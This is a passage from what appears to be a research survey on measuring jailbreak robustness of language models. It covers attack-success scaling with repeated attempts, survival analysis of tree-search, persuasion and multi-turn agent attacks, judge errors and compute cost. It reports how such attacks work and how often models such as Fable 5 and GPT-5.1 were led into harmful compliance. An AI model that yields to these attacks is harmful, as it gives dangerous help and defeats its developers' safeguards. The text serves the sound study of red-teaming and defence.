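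It is less clear why the tail has the right form. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that people who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report tidy patterns. Hughes and colleagues provide some support for the first guess. They ranked requests by how many attempts each one needed, and the rankings for different models mostly had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests are harder to get answered whichever model receives them. The correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content.

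### Two models with the same score at one attempt

An example shows how much the spread matters. Suppose an even model gives harmful help 10% of the time on every request. An uneven model gives it 46% of the time on a fifth of the requests, perhaps on topics that its training neglected, and 1% of the time on the rest. The uneven model's average is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01, which is also 10%, so a test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish the two models.

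| Attempt | Hazard, even model | ASR@N, even model | Hazard, uneven model | ASR@N, uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 6.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 4.1% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 2.0% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 1.0% | 28% |
| 100 | 10% | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 71% |

The even model's hazard never changes, but the uneven model's falls from 10% to 6.4% at the second attempt, although no request became any harder to break. The first attempt breaks almost half of the weakly protected requests and hardly any of the others, so the weak ones' share of the unbroken requests falls from 20% to 12%. The hazard at the second attempt is therefore 0.12 × 0.46 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.064. By the tenth attempt almost all of the weak requests have been broken, and the hazard is close to the 1% of the well-protected requests.

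How early the successes come is a misleading measure of the depth of these models' safety training. The uneven model looks shallower by this measure, because 36% of its successes within ten attempts come on the first, compared with 15% for the even model. Yet after ten attempts it still protects 72% of the requests, while the even model protects 35%. The uneven model's falling hazard also doesn't show that it grows more resistant under attack.

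A researcher could tell the two cases apart by making a fixed number of attempts at every request and counting all the successes. The uneven model's requests would then fall into two obvious groups. Stopping at the first success, as a real attacker would, loses most of that information.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the result from a smaller test. One method is to estimate each request's success probability from, say, 100 attempts and calculate the chance of at least one success in 1,000. This fails for requests with no successes in the test, because it estimates their probability as zero and predicts that no number of attempts will succeed, though many have a true probability of one in a few hundred.

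Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole spread of probabilities at once. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

Near zero this behaves like p^(α−1), which is the tail that the theorem requires, with α as the exponent. Averaging over the distribution gives

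ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The researchers choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. Requests with no successes then count as evidence of a tail near zero instead of as certain refusals.

Their preferred version also uses the success rate measured in the small test. If a share S of the requests remains unbroken after n attempts, the predicted share still unbroken after N attempts is S · (n/N)^α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the researchers used in a simulation, about 74% of the requests break within 100 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts then leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken, so the success rate rises to 89% at 1,000 attempts and 96% at 10,000.

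Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was about 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini. The method can also predict how many attempts a given success rate will take. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For another, it predicted 382 and the true number was 320.

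In this formula, a larger α means survivors disappear faster. The paper contradicts this at one point by describing a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, so anyone comparing fitted values should follow the formula.

The fitted α describes a particular combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, not the model alone. With random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. Feng and colleagues note that a different set of requests may change the fitted values and every prediction made from them.

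The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that generates adversarial endings for the prompt did better than random text changes on a single attempt. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the generated endings. This would happen if the generated endings worked well on some requests and almost never on others, as with the uneven model above.

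Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and a fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the template's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. This comparison is less clean because the change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

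A claim that one attack is stronger than another, or that one model is safer than another, is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

### Making every request harder by the same factor

Suppose a developer improves a model so that a harmful response to any request becomes c times rarer. For small p, the chance of surviving N attempts is close to e^(−pN). After the improvement it is close to e^(−pN/c), which is what the old model would have after N/c attempts. This holds for every request, so it holds for the average:

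new ASR@N ≈ old ASR@(N/c).

The attacker needs c times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. If the old curve followed a power law, the new one is

−log(ASR@N) = a · (N/c)^(−b) = (a · c^b) · N^(−b).

The coefficient rises from a to a · c^b, and the exponent stays the same. On logarithmic axes, the line shifts to the right with its slope unchanged.

A large improvement can therefore look small when success is measured over many attempts. If every harmful response from Claude 3.5 Sonnet became ten times rarer, the success rate at one attempt would fall tenfold. At 10,000 attempts, it would fall only from 78% to about 62%, based on the line drawn through the model's figures.

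The approximation holds only when each attempt has a small chance of success. If an attempt succeeds half the time, cutting that chance tenfold, to 5%, multiplies the attempts needed by about 13.5, not 10. This matters little for large N, because the exponent depends on the requests that still haven't succeeded after many attempts, and those have small probabilities.

Attackers can likewise raise every probability at once. Hughes and colleagues preceded each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of made-up conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. This prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. Adding it to random text changes cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274, with no change to the model's training.

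Real models seem to differ in roughly this way. Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents for many models but very different coefficients, as expected if the models' success probabilities on a shared set of requests differed mainly by a common factor. The match is only rough, because the number of attempts each request needed was less consistent between models than the order of difficulty.

### The dispute over very large numbers of attempts

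The theorem concerns what happens as N grows without limit, and researchers disagree about that part of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly, with and without a string of crafted tokens added to each request. They made the strings with two automatic optimisation methods. Without a string, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power of N. With a strong one, it fell as

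C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

where ν is the exponent of the power law and μ measures the strength of an additional exponential decline. At first the power law dominates, and then the exponential factor takes over.

Halder and colleagues explain the curve's shape by how safe the safest requests are. Let s be the upper limit, across requests, on the probability of a safe response. If s is 1, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the share of requests that survive N attempts without a harmful response falls as a power law. If s is below 1, every request has at least a 1 − s chance of a harmful response on each attempt, and the surviving share is also multiplied by s^N. At s = 0.99, that factor is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Halder and colleagues argue that a strong attack pushes s below 1. They report that GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law under attack,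 whereas the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not.

If this is right, the far end of the curve would show whether an attack on a model leaves any requests almost perfectly protected.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the meaning of the crossover. The experiments used five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public benchmark. In most of them, Biroli added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the request's tokens inside the model, rather than altering its letters. For the two main models, Biroli drew 100 noisy versions of each request with 300 responses to each, then separately tested 10,000 versions with one response each.

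Biroli's model of the attack comes from the physics of particles that escape over a barrier by random thermal motion. The chance that one response to a noisy version is harmful is

p = e^(−u − v/T),

capped at 1, where u is a barrier that belongs to the request, v is a further barrier that depends on the particular version, and T is the temperature. The value of u varies between requests according to a normal distribution. The value of v varies between versions according to an exponential distribution, whose average differs from one request to another. Five numbers describe all of this variation for a given model.

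Some direct evidence supports the division into two barriers. When Biroli changed the temperature, u stayed the same and v/T changed as the formula requires. A simple probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, also predicted about two thirds of the variation between versions of a request. That fits the earlier finding that a few versions of a request work much better than the rest.

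Each request has an overall barrier, which is minus the logarithm of its success probability p, averaged over versions. These barriers follow roughly a normal distribution, so the probabilities follow a log-normal one. As p approaches zero, the log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so by the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, the success curve cannot follow an exact power law. Its slope, which would be constant under a power law, should keep increasing slowly with N.

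For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose with the number of attempts, from 0.33 at 30 to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, the corresponding values were 0.13, 0.37 and 0.65. When Biroli used 100 versions per request to predict survival at up to 10,000, the predictions for the two main language models were wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while those from the Beta model were wrong by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The choice of distribution matters less over shorter ranges. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

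On this view, the crossover occurs because any finite benchmark has a hardest request. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the average failure rate depends on that request alone, and the chance of failing on a single request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. To test this, Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential decline began later in larger subsets. If a fixed lower limit on the chance of a harmful response had caused the decline, its starting point would have stopped shifting as the subsets grew.

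Part of the crossover in these data came from the judge's errors. According to the main judge, the exponential decline on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began after about 100 attempts. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and estimated that only 14% of the responses flagged by that judge were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, the main judge flagged 97 responses that a second, stricter judge did not, and people agreed that just 2 of them were harmful. The main judge was wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the responses to those requests, so with enough attempts it would record a success even on a request that the model never answered. With the stricter judge, the predicted crossover moved to about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

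Judge error could also have affected the results of Halder and colleagues, who used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as their judge. If a judge wrongly flags a small share of the responses to every request, even the safest request appears to have some chance of failure, which is the condition they describe. Judge error can't easily explain their whole result, because the crossover appeared only when they added the crafted strings. But such strings can also make a model produce odd or broken text, which a judge may be more likely to misclassify.

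The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Biroli's model covers only attacks that draw each variation independently, and Biroli excludes optimised strings like those that produced Halder and colleagues' crossover. A strong optimised string might leave no request safe, while the crossover under random noise comes from the size of the benchmark. Repeating the subset test with optimised strings and a careful judge would show whether benchmark size explains their crossover too.

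Biroli's barriers also don't rank models by safety, because the fitted barrier depends on the noise level, which Biroli tuned separately for each model. The same amount of noise affects different models very differently, so Biroli adjusted it until the typical request succeeded in 1% to 5% of attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small increase in noise raised the typical success rate from 0% to 18%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fitted barrier corresponded to a typical success probability of about 0.1% at the lowest noise level tested and about 5% at the level used in the main experiment.

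The choice of judge can even reverse which model appears safer. Biroli describes the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as safer than the 3-billion one, and with the main judge, attacks' typical success probability was lower on the larger model, at 1.2% compared with 4.6%. With the stricter judge, it was 0.23% on the larger model and 0.15% on the smaller one, making the smaller model harder to break.

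### What the exponent measures

The exponent, whether constant or drifting, describes how unevenly success probabilities are spread across requests, and in particular how many requests have a probability close to zero. It also depends partly on the choice of requests, since a benchmark with many requests that no model ever answers will produce a small exponent even for a badly protected model.

The exponent doesn't measure token depth, because depth affects the curve only through the per-request success probability. Deeper training would leave the exponent unchanged if it reduced that probability by the same factor on every request, but would change it if it deepened protection on only some topics. Making refusal openings more reliable, whether uniformly or only on some topics, would have the same effects.

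The spread is informative about refusal training if the model, the noise and the judge stay the same. Biroli used equal noise on the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The typical success probability was about 49% in the base version and 1.2% in the trained one. A request one standard deviation harder than average was 1.4 times less likely to succeed than the average request in the base version, and 5.8 times less likely in the trained one. The main judge's false alarms make the exact values doubtful, but stricter labels gave the trained version an even wider spread. Training made harmful responses much rarer overall but protected against some requests far better than others, so an attacker with a fixed number of attempts would still find the weakly protected ones first.

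## When adaptive attacks first succeed

In best-of-N sampling, every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, so the hazard (the chance that the next attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed) changes only because weakly protected requests succeed early and drop out. An adaptive attacker may improve by learning from the model's replies, or may run out of ideas, and either would change the hazard even if the model stayed the same. The timing of the first success therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the model and the requests.

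Franco's 2026 red-team study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence provides many such timings. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study covers three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

### Four kinds of attack on three models

The study's 7,826 harmful requests cover ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories. An automated toolkit attacked the models with tree search of up to three steps, single-line refinement (repeatedly rewriting one prompt), one-shot persuasion and static disguises.

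During each attack, one model scored the replies. Only the replies it flagged went to the panel of five judge models, and at least four judges had to agree for a reply to count as a jailbreak.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| Single-line refinement | 333 (about 8%), 38 of 55 subcategories | 177 (4.70%), 27 of 55 subcategories | not run |
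| One-shot persuasion | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Static disguises | 80 (0.17%) | 17 (0.04%) | not run |

Static disguises worked in under 0.2% of runs on either model. Tree search had the highest success rate against all three models, but the comparison with single-line refinement is rough because a software fault stopped the refinement runs on Fable 5 partway through, and the runs on Opus 4.8 also skipped some subcategories.

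The panel could remove the scorer's false alarms but couldn't recover harmful replies that the scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. For tree search and persuasion combined, the four-vote rule gives success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. If one vote is enough, the rates are 10.39%, 4.45% and 9.91%, and Opus 4.8 replaces Fable 5.1 as the model with the highest rate. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

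The models were vulnerable to different kinds of requests. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% of those to Fable 5 and 1.1% of those to Fable 5.1. On child-safety requests, the rates were 18.6%, 10.2% and 5.5%, respectively.

### First successes in tree search

Franco also recorded the step at which each tree search first succeeded. Step one accounts for 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 (54%). Dividing each count by the number of requests still unbroken gives the hazard.

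| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First successes at step 1 | 247 | 364 |
| Hazard at step 1 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| First successes at steps 2 and 3 | 230 | 306 |
| Average hazard per later step | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Unbroken after step 3 | 93.9% | 91.4% |

Against both models, the hazard fell by about half after the first step. Saying that "more than half of the successes came at step one" makes this drop sound larger than it is, because about a third of the successes in a three-step search would come at step one even with a small, constant hazard.

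These step counts don't match the panel-confirmed totals of 393 for Fable 5 and 685 for Fable 5.1. The step count is higher than the confirmed total for one model and lower for the other, so the step counts can't simply be the successes before the panel removed false alarms. Some of the mismatch may come from an earlier version of the study, which required two votes from a three-judge panel.

At least for Fable 5, the hazard drops after step one however this is resolved. If the 393 confirmed successes are all among the 477, then 84 must be removed. Removing all 84 from step one would leave it with 163 successes and a hazard of 2.1%, still above the 1.5% at later steps. Removing them all from the later steps would leave the hazard at 3.2% for step one and lower it to about 1.0% afterward. Step one's share of successes could be between 41% and 63%.

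### Survival analysis of attacks on agents

Talokar and colleagues provide a longer record of first successes. They attacked agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search or a file system. For each multi-stage harmful task, one model wrote a series of strategies, each with a harmless-looking persona and a plan that divided the task into phases. A second model played the persona and talked to the agent, adjusting its messages whenever the agent refused or failed. The attack succeeded if the agent completed every phase of one plan.

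The researchers tried up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and stopped at the first success. The 176 prompts came from 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. In English, the attack eventually succeeded on about 85% of the prompts against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To show when these successes came, Talokar and colleagues calculate the survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier formula. If n_k prompts are still unbroken before strategy k, and d_k of them break on it, the estimated survival after s strategies is

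Sur(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − d_s/n_s).

The discovery curve, Dis(s) = 1 − Sur(s), is ASR@N with strategies counted instead of attempts. Every censored prompt had received all ten strategies, so the estimate of Sur(s) equals the share of prompts still unbroken after s strategies. The two would differ if the researchers had given up on some prompts earlier than on others.

They summarise each curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), which is the area under the discovery curve up to the budget S:

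RMJD(S) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S).

A prompt adds 10 to the total before averaging if it is jailbroken on the first of ten strategies, 1 if it is jailbroken on the tenth, and nothing if it is never jailbroken. In the earlier made-up example of ten requests and five attempts, RMJD(5) is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.7, out of a possible 5.

The measure is useful for separating models with similar final success rates, but used alone it can hide large differences in how early and how often attacks succeed. For example, RMJD(10) is 2.0 if 20% of prompts break on the first strategy and none afterwards. It is also 2.0 if nothing breaks until the sixth strategy and 40% break then.

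On the discovery curves, the five agents rank in much the same order at every budget, with Qwen3-Next the most fragile and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. The researchers graded how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 when given the original harmful prompt once, 28.0 with five strategies and 32.3 with ten. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.2, 57.2 and 61.8. For these agents, the second five strategies increased the score much less than the first five did, but still increased it.

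The 176 prompts provide less evidence than 176 independent prompts would, because four wordings of one task are likely to succeed or fail together. Confidence intervals that treat the prompts as independent will therefore be too narrow.

### Comparing hazards within the same task

Survival analysis can also separate the difficulty of a task from other influences on the hazard. Talokar and colleagues did this for language, repeating the attacks in six languages besides English. They fitted a Cox model, in which the hazard for task i at strategy s is

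hᵢ(s) · exp(β),

where hᵢ(s) is a baseline that belongs to the task and exp(β) is a multiplier that belongs to the language. Each task has its own baseline, so easy tasks are compared only with themselves. A multiplier of 2 means that an unbroken task is twice as likely to break on the next strategy as it would be in English.

For Gemini 3 Flash, the multiplier for Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 (95% confidence interval). For Qwen3-Next, the multiplier for Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74, so the agent looked safer in Telugu than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences.

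The Telugu result shows that hazards can be a misleading measure of refusal. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that Qwen3-Next often went along with the attack in Telugu but used its tools badly, so the output didn't achieve the harmful aim. These failures made the attack take longer, and safety training may have had nothing to do with the delay.

In English, 98 of the 176 prompts to GPT-5.1 survived all ten strategies and were therefore censored. The same ten plans broke 58 of those 98 in at least one other language. Some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts rather than the language, but either way, most of the censored prompts could be broken.

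### Whether early success means shallow training

In Franco's data, tree search failed to break Fable 5 within three steps for 94% of requests. It succeeded at the first step for 3.2% of requests, which is about half of its successes. A researcher who looked only at the successes would wrongly conclude that tree search breaks Fable 5 almost at once.

The fall in the hazard has several possible explanations that have nothing to do with how deep the training goes.

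Requests differ in difficulty, as they did for the uneven model in the discussion of repeated sampling. A very small group of easy requests is enough to produce Franco's figures, even if no request gets harder as the attack goes on. Suppose 2% of the requests to Fable 5 succeed 90% of the time at each step, and the other 98% succeed 1.4% of the time. The expected result is 248 successes at step one and 226 over the next two steps, compared with 247 and 230 in the data.

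This explanation is plausible because the weak spots are so uneven across categories. It is also partly compatible with the idea that training is shallow. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 fail on different requests, some of the difficulty must come from how each model was trained or from the safeguards around it. Early success would then suggest gaps in what the training covers, but it wouldn't show whether protection reaches far into a response.

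The order of an attack's attempts matters too. In the agent study, a language model wrote the strategies in numbered batches, and the attack tried them in that order. A model asked for ten ideas may well list its best or most obvious ones first, which would make the hazard fall even if all the tasks were equally hard. Tree search also follows an order, trying new rewordings in its first step and then refining the best-scoring ones in later steps.

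Randomizing the order of the strategies would test this explanation. No position in the list would then have better strategies on average, so a falling hazard would have to come from differences between tasks. Reshuffling the existing records wouldn't work because each one ends at its first success, as in the best-of-N data. Researchers would have to run all ten strategies on every prompt.

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the timing of first success depends on the attacker. Rewarding an attacking model for early success moved its first successes about one to three turns earlier against the same target models. In the agent study, replacing the model that wrote the strategies with a weaker one reduced the average harm score against Qwen3-Next from about 70 to 59. Weakening the models that carried out and checked the attack made almost no difference.

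A defender can also lower a model's harm score without retraining it. Talokar and colleagues added a short safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and the model's harm score on English tasks fell by 39%. Its score on harmless tasks fell by about 6%.

Some adaptive attacks that fail on the first turn are about as likely to succeed on later ones. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a multi-turn attack that succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time within five. If both figures describe the same requests, an attack that had not yet succeeded had, on average, about a 32% chance of succeeding on each of the four later turns. The paper suggests that long conversations wear down a model's defences. The steady success rate is weak support for that. If requests differ in difficulty, the rate should fall as the easy ones drop out,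 so something must have offset the fall. Weakened defences could have done so, but the attacker could just as well have got better at writing prompts.

### How many attempts one step contains

A "step" of tree search is also a poor unit of effort because it contains several attempts. Franco used the HackAgent toolkit, and the example settings in its documentation run four searches in parallel. With settings like these, a single step may involve about a dozen prompts. If Franco's settings were similar, a first-step success could have come anywhere from the first prompt to about the twelfth.

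If a step consists of twelve equally effective, independent prompts, a step hazard of 3.2% corresponds to a success probability of about 0.27% per prompt, so an attacker who sent only one would almost certainly fail. Breaking a model at the first step is therefore very different from breaking it at the first attempt, and only the latter would suggest that the model fails against the first clever rewording.

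The number of prompts may also vary between steps, since the search drops weak lines of attack and expands strong ones. A step with more prompts has a higher hazard even if the prompts are no better. To compare steps fairly, a researcher would need to record how many prompts were sent before each success.

The same problem affects the agent study, where one strategy can take up to ten turns. It also affects comparisons between attacks. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and strategies, and some lost much of their apparent advantage. They conclude that the success rate partly measures how much the attacker was allowed to search. They also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could work about as well as generating many different ones. Some of what looks like adaptation may therefore be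 repeated sampling, which would make the number of prompts more informative than the number of steps.

### Whether the remaining refusals are stable

Franco interprets the early successes as a sign of almost the opposite of shallow training. On this reading, a model that resists the first step mostly keeps resisting, so its deeper refusal behaviour is stable. The same figures can therefore be evidence of weak training, because the successes came so soon, or of strong training, because so few came later.

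Three steps are too few to support Franco's reading. The hazard against Fable 5 fell to about 1.5% per step, but the two later steps can't show whether it would have kept falling. If it stayed at 1.5%, the share of broken requests would rise from 6% after three steps to about 28% after twenty. If it halved at every further step, the share would never go much above 7.5%. The data fit both cases, but the share would be roughly stable only in the second.

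Longer attacks on other models suggest that models often comply later with requests they first refused. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) extended failed five-turn attacks by five turns and gained further successes against all six models they tested, including recent ones. These attacks were conversations rather than tree searches, so they don't show whether a fourth step would have succeeded against Fable 5. But they make it risky to assume that a model will keep refusing a request because it did so throughout a short attack.

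A weaker version of Franco's claim holds. Within the three steps, refinement did not make the surviving requests break faster. The hazard fell, though it could have risen if the attack had been learning quickly from the model's replies. This result reflects this attacker's ability to learn as much as the model's refusals.

### Unanswered requests

The attack success rates in Franco's table count every run, including those in which the model returned an empty reply. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that returns many of them will have a low attack success rate regardless of how it behaves when it answers. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the time, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the runs in which the model returned some text.

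| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all runs | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered runs | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all runs | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered runs | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Opus 4.8 failed 1.7 times as often as Fable 5 over all runs. The rates imply that Opus 4.8 also answered about 1.6 times as often (84% of the time compared with 52%), which accounts for nearly all of the gap. When Fable 5 did answer, it was about as easy to break as the older model.

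Persuasion gives a different result. Fable 5 also answered less often here, but empty replies can't explain the gaps between the models. Among answered runs, Opus 4.8 still failed more than four times as often as Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 nearly fourteen times as often. Fable 5 seems to have been much better at resisting a single persuasive rewording, but no better at resisting a search that allowed repeated attempts.

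These comparisons are weakened because each model's rate covers only the requests it answered. If Fable 5 tended to leave the most obviously dangerous requests unanswered, its rate covers a different and perhaps more ambiguous set. Comparing only the requests that all three models answered would remove much of this problem. An answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model cooperated, since the text may be a refusal, or may begin as one and then turn harmful.

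The cause of the empty replies is also unclear. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have safety classifiers that can decline a request and return no content. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside evaluators of Fable 5 encountered these refusals. The classifiers screened prompts for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering, and blocked flagged prompts before they reached the model. Opus 4.8 may also have been affected, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop a response on any model from Claude 4 onwards.

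If classifiers caused most of the empty replies, then much of the low success rate of attacks on Fable 5 comes from system-level safeguards and is no evidence about the model's refusal training. Fable 5's very low failure rate on cybersecurity requests fits this explanation, because the classifiers screen that subject, but it would also fit stronger training on it. The raw success rates can't be used to judge how deep the model's training goes, but they still describe what an attacker using the service would face, because an empty reply withholds help just as a refusal does.

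Blocked prompts could also explain part of the low hazard at steps two and three. A blocked prompt returns an empty reply, which gives the attacker little to use in the next attempt, and some searches may have received no text to adapt to before those steps.

### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

The attacking model also changed between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with prompts written by a version of Qwen3-32B altered to remove its refusals, and attacked Fable 5.1 with prompts from a similarly altered version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Any difference between the two Fable models' results could come from the change of attacker, so it is limited evidence about the effect of retraining.

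Franco gives three reasons to think that the difference between the attacking models doesn't fully explain the results. First, the two attackers are of similar size and come from the same family. Second, tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests to Fable 5.1 as on those to Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. Third, the success rate rose eighteenfold for persuasion but less than twofold for tree search, and a stronger attacker should help all kinds of attack about equally.

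The child-safety result is the most convincing of these, because it is hard to see how a better attacker would produce it. The argument about equal help is weaker. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on a single piece of writing, so a better writer could improve it a lot, whereas tree search gives a poor writer several chances to improve. Still, a slightly newer attacker model of about the same size seems unlikely to account for an eighteenfold rise. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco had not done so.

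In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacking model also scored the replies during the attack, while a separate scorer did so in the rest of the study. The panel of five judges could later reject a reply the scorer had wrongly flagged, but it couldn't change when the scorer had flagged it. A scorer with a lower bar for success would tend to flag replies sooner, so the slightly higher share of first-step successes against Fable 5.1 (54% compared with 52%) is not evidence that its protection fails earlier.

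## Effort measured in computing and in expert hours

The number of attempts is a poor measure for comparing effort across attacks, because each attempt in a gradient-based attack takes much more work than trying a ready-made prompt that disguises the request. Two models that both break on the tenth attempt may have required very different amounts of effort.

In security engineering, a system's work factor is the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. An attacker could break most ciphers by trying every key, so engineers call a cipher secure if that would take far more computing than any attacker could obtain. For a language model, the work factor is the effort needed to jailbreak it, which researchers have begun to estimate in computing, money and hours of expert labour.

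### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens of text takes about 2 · N · L of them. The researchers attack each harmful request until it breaks or until λ attempts have failed, and they calculate two quantities for each λ:

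- R(λ), the share of requests broken within λ attempts, which is ASR@N under another name
- C(λ), the average number of FLOPs spent per request by that point

The risk-compute curve plots risk, R(λ), against compute, C(λ). Compute-to-50%-risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 50%, and it is infinite if the attack never succeeds on at least half of the requests.

The cheapest of the three attacks they ran is a static one that puts the request into a randomly chosen stock disguise. If the response has Lᵣ tokens and a judge model needs J FLOPs to read it, one attempt costs

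2 · N · Lᵣ + J.

The gradient-based attack runs the model on 128 candidate prompts at each step and also calculates a gradient, which counts as three more runs. With Lₚ tokens in each prompt, one step costs

131 · 2 · N · Lₚ + 2 · N · Lᵣ + J.

Against a model with 8 billion parameters, a gradient step takes about six to seven times as much compute as a static attempt. An adaptive refinement attempt takes as much as a static attempt plus one run of the language model that rewrites the prompt. An attacker who read the responses themselves would save J, the compute used to judge them automatically, which would widen the relative gap between the attacks that use the least compute and those that use the most.

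None of these attacks takes much computing time. The two faster attacks took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor to make ten attempts at each of 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The gradient attack took three to ten hours, or one to three minutes per request. Computing time at this scale is useful for comparing models and attacks, but it wouldn't deter anyone.

### How later training changed the cost

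Tulu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate version for each stage of training: supervised examples, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all of these versions, as well as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a variant with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives the share of 200 HarmBench requests for which an attack succeeded within ten attempts, with compute-to-50%-risk in trillions of FLOPs in brackets.

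| Model | Static disguises | Adaptive refinement | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 100% (9.2) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (59.3) |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 50% (52.4) | 42% (never) | 31% (never) |
| Tulu 3, preference-trained | 67% (40.9) | 75% (79.9) | 52% (521.2) |
| Tulu 3, final | 90% (25.7) | 79% (72.4) | 54% (503.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% (21.2) | 98% (31.3) | 36% (never) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% (24.5) | 75% (44.8) | 67% (189.0) |

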